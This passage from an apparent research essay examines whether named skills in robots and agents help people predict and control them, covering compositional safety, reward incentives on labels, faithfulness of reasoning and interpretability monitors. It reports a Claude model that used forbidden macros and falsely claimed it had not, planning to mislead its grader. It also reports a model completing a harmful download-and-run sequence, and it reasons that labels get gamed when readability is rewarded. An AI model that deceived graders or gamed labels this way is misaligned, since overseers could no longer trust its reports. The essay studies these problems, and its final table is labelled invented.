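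The problem comes from modularity, which is part of what makes skills attractive. Klissarov and colleagues define it as being able to reuse a solution without concern for exactly how it works, but here the way the skill works breaks the vase. A better description would be, for example, "fetch the cup and sweep aside whatever stands to its left". People could find it if a prediction test also covered what else in the room would change. Verma's method, which lists the facts that each capability changes, would find it too, provided the user's vocabulary included the vase.

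Engineers could also try to train the harm away. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2021), in *Safe option-critic*, add a safety term to the option-critic objective:

J = Q + ψC, with C = −E[δ²].

Q is the expected reward, δ is the gap between a step's result and the result the agent expected, and ψ sets the weight of the safety term. This treats safety as predictability, which suits one of the test environments, a grid with slippery cells where the reward varies, but not the vase.

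Suppose the agent loses 5 points for breaking a vase and receives no other rewards. If a skill always breaks the vase, the agent learns to predict the loss, so Q = −5 and C = 0. If a skill breaks it one time in ten, Q = −0.5 and C = −2.25. When ψ is above 2, the skill that always breaks the vase scores higher on the objective. If the reward doesn't include the vase, neither term penalises the damage.

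### Harmless skills that do harm together

Jain and colleagues also claim that a hierarchy "would automatically be safe in behaviour" if every part of it respects the safety conditions, but skills that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Suppose the robot has one skill that opens the living-room window to air a fourth-floor flat and another that lets the cat out of the bedroom. If the robot uses both on the same morning, the cat could fall from the window and die.

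Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that this can happen whenever a result requires two conditions at once. The proof uses the closure cl(A), which contains everything a system can reach by starting from A and applying its rules repeatedly. With the single rule that an open window and a loose cat lead to a fall,

cl({open window}) = {open window}
cl({loose cat}) = {loose cat}
cl({open window, loose cat}) = {open window, loose cat, fall}.

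The two starting points lead to the fall only in combination. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that security researchers have studied similar failures for decades. Such joint conditions are common, though most are harmless. Spera found them in 42.6 percent of 900 recorded runs in which agents used several tools.

Jain and colleagues' claim still holds for some safety conditions. If no option ever enters a forbidden cell, no sequence of options can, because a sequence visits only the cells its options visit. The same reasoning applies to the cat example if "let the cat out" has to be safe from every state in which it can start, including those with an open window. The claim fails when each skill is safe only in the situations where someone tested it. An initiation set could rule out starting with a window open, but Jain and colleagues let every option start anywhere. Their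 measure of risk can also grow over a sequence of skills. If ten skills each add an independent variance of 1 to the total reward, the total reward has a variance of 10.

A list of approved skills can't solve this problem in general. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a corresponding result for agents. Suppose A1 is safe with B2, and A2 is safe with B1, but A1 is dangerous with B1. A list that permits both safe pairs must include all four agents, so it also permits the dangerous pair. A monitor that could read what every agent was doing would help, but the agents may belong to different owners.

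Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often two written skills are unsafe together though each is acceptable alone. They searched the text and code of 1,520 skills from a public registry for eight capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network, and listed ten forbidden combinations. For example, an agent with one skill that reads files and another that uses the network could leak private data. Of the 1,520 skills, 651 passed the check alone. Among the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, 22.25 percent contained a forbidden combination.

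That figure is too high, because the search also picked up capabilities that skills only mentioned or used harmlessly. After people reviewed 200 of the flagged combinations, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2 percent were real risks. About 4 percent of pairs would then be risky, if a further assumption about overlapping combinations holds.

Whether harm follows also depends on the language model. In a test with skills that could together download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 began the harmful sequence in response to all 39 direct requests and completed it in 36 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. When only the skills varied and the request stayed the same, models complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. A person who read every skill would therefore learn something about the agent's abilities but little about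 whether it would carry out a harmful request.

Checking combinations of skills by hand soon becomes impractical. An agent with 20 skills has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, ignoring order. Software can check pairs quickly, but only for the dangers on its list.

### The same name after more training

A skill's name can also become wrong after people have tested it. Suppose a robot's "carry the cup" skill passes every test in March. The company then trains the robot to work faster, and by June it swings the cup round corners and spills the coffee. The display still shows "carry the cup", because the new training rewarded speed and nothing linked the name to the way the robot carried the cup in March.

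The closest evidence comes from written reasoning. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, on 200 scenes. The first had learned from annotated examples, and the second had received further training that rewarded its driving. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The second version often matched an expert driver's path more closely even when its reasoning hadn't changed or had become worse. Sideways steering improved most reliably when the reasoning improved, but readers couldn't have relied on the reasoning to judge how the driving had changed.

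Keeping the skills frozen while the agent learns when to use them would prevent some of this drift, but it would also prevent the skills from improving. If the skills aren't frozen, people have to repeat the tests after each update, and detecting small changes takes many test situations. If people's predictions about a skill fell from 90 percent correct to 80, a standard statistical test would need about 200 situations before the update and 200 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

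### Rewarding readable labels

An obvious way to get better names is to reward them. Suppose training uses

total reward = task reward + w × people's rating of the label.

The robot pushes against whatever is in front of it. It can label this "shove forward", which people rate 3 out of 10, or "open the door", which they rate 9. If the label has no effect on the motors, changing it to "open the door" adds 6w to the reward without reducing the task reward. If the label does affect the motors, the change might spoil a movement that worked, but training can restore the lost task reward by making the motors less sensitive to the label. In both cases the ratings improve, and the label becomes a worse guide to the behaviour.

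The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. A system that scores only the text can't distinguish the reasoning behind an answer from a plausible story made up afterwards. The survey adds that faithfulness is hard to restore once a model has lost it.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was rewarded when its decisions depended on its written reasoning. The model ended up about as faithful as it was before, and as a model rewarded only for accuracy. The paper attributes this to the fact that damaging the text affected decisions mostly by disrupting its format. A model could therefore earn the reward by needing some text in the right place, whatever the text said. Repeated runs with the same reward also differed more than runs with different rewards, so the experiment could have missed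 a small benefit.

Foutter and colleagues had more success with a network that checks whether each step of the reasoning fits the scene, the other steps and the car's path. Training on the network's scores raised their measure of faithfulness by 4 percent over an existing method that rewards agreement between reasoning and action, and by 18 percent over training on the path alone. But they point out that a model could pass every check and still compute its path in a way its reasoning doesn't describe.

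It may work better to train for faithfulness and let readability follow. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised a legibility score by 1.5 points, while training for correct answers alone lowered it by 2.1. The idea that rewarding readable skill names would weaken their link to behaviour is a prediction from the incentives. Researchers could test it directly by rewarding people's ratings of the names and then swapping the skills, which none of these experiments did.

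### Three designs

People can look for skills in an agent that has already finished training. This approach suits agents that someone else built and nobody can retrain. It leaves the agent's performance unchanged, but it covers only the behaviour that the discovered skills capture. The results from Minecraft and the simulated ant suggest that both coverage and control are still limited.

Engineers can instead build an agent that acts only through named skills. A person can then see every choice between skills, and the surrounding program can block a choice, as it does with enforced plans. This makes the agent less flexible. *RoboThink* (2026) notes that the planning part of such a robot can send the moving part only instructions that the moving part has learned to follow. Klissarov and colleagues add that a fixed set of skills may exclude the best possible behaviour, as with the stuck door.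 However, the agent may learn a reasonable solution much faster.

A designer could let the robot use unnamed movements when no named skill fits, and record each time it does. The share of time spent on them would measure how much of the robot's behavior the named skills don't cover. Even a share of 3 percent could matter a lot, because the robot would use these movements mostly in situations the designer hadn't foreseen.

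The remaining approach is to read the agent's internal activity without looking for skills. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards this kind of work because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their outputs and written reasoning less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

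*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a language model turns a set of activations into a short text, and another turns the text back into activations. Training rewards a close match between the original and reconstructed activations. In one case, a Claude model had instructions not to use macros (stored shortcuts in a program), but it used one and added a line stating that it hadn't. Its written output didn't explain this, but the translated activations described a plan to mislead whoever graded the work.

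The translations often contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur. They also edited a translation to replace a planned rhyme about a rabbit with one about a mouse, and when they fed the change back into the model, it followed the edit about half the time. The translations became more informative during training, but their writing quality declined.

Reading activations leaves the agent's performance unchanged, but it takes a lot of computation. The tool writes about 500 tokens, or pieces of words, for every token it examines. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would need 5 million tokens of explanation, which is around the practical limit. People therefore have to choose which parts to read and may miss something in the rest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are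 still poorly understood.

For a household robot, acting through named skills looks like the best starting point, because people can see and block each choice before the robot moves. The other methods can then help show what happens inside a skill. A general-purpose language model is a harder case, because much of its value comes from doing things that nobody has listed.

### An evaluation of one robot

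Suppose a company wants to know whether people can use the 20 skills discovered in its household robot to understand, predict and correct its behavior. It could run the recognition, prediction and control tests as follows.

To test recognition, ten people who know nothing about the algorithm separately watch clips of each skill, filmed in several homes, and write a name for it. They also name 20 groups of clips chosen along random directions in the code space, mixed in with the skills. Two other people, who don't know which groups are skills, then judge which names mean the same thing. A skill passes if at least eight of its ten names agree.

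To test prediction, 20 new people each see 20 unfamiliar situations, including awkward ones such as an upside-down cup or a door that opens towards the robot. They choose what will happen, including what else in the room will change, then see the skill's name and choose again. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a score for language models that would also suit this test. Each prediction scores +1 if the explanation changes a wrong answer to a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise.

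To control the agent, engineers swap one skill's code for another's. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) isolates the effect of an instruction by keeping the images, the robot's state and the random noise fixed and comparing the resulting motor commands. *STAGE* (2026) adds rewordings that shouldn't change the robot's action, and forbidden or impossible commands that should stop it. Engineers can run the same tests on skill codes, then run the robot to see whether different motor commands lead to different results. They should also test pairs of skills in sequence.

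Engineers must prepare the robot for changes to its skills. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes that the model's training covered. A robot that has never had to work without one of its skills may freeze when someone disables one, whatever that skill normally does.

These invented results are for a robot that passes the recognition test and fails the control test.

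| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 of 10 people give the same name | 18 of 20 skills | 3 of 20 random groups |
| People predict the outcome correctly | 296 of 400 with the name | 232 of 400 without it |
| The robot does what the swapped-in skill's name implies | 22 of 200 swaps | 16 of 200 runs without a swap |
| The robot carries the cup successfully | 46 of 50 runs with "carry the cup" disabled | 48 of 50 runs with it enabled |

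People clearly recognise the skills. The names also help them predict what the robot will do, correcting 88 wrong answers and making 24 right ones wrong, for an average score of 0.16. But swapping a skill produces the behaviour its name implies only 11 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent without a swap, and chance could easily account for the difference. Disabling "carry the cup" also has little effect. Someone watching this robot could use the names to decide when to press the emergency stop, but an engineer who replaced "open the oven" with "wait" should expect the robot to open the oven anyway.
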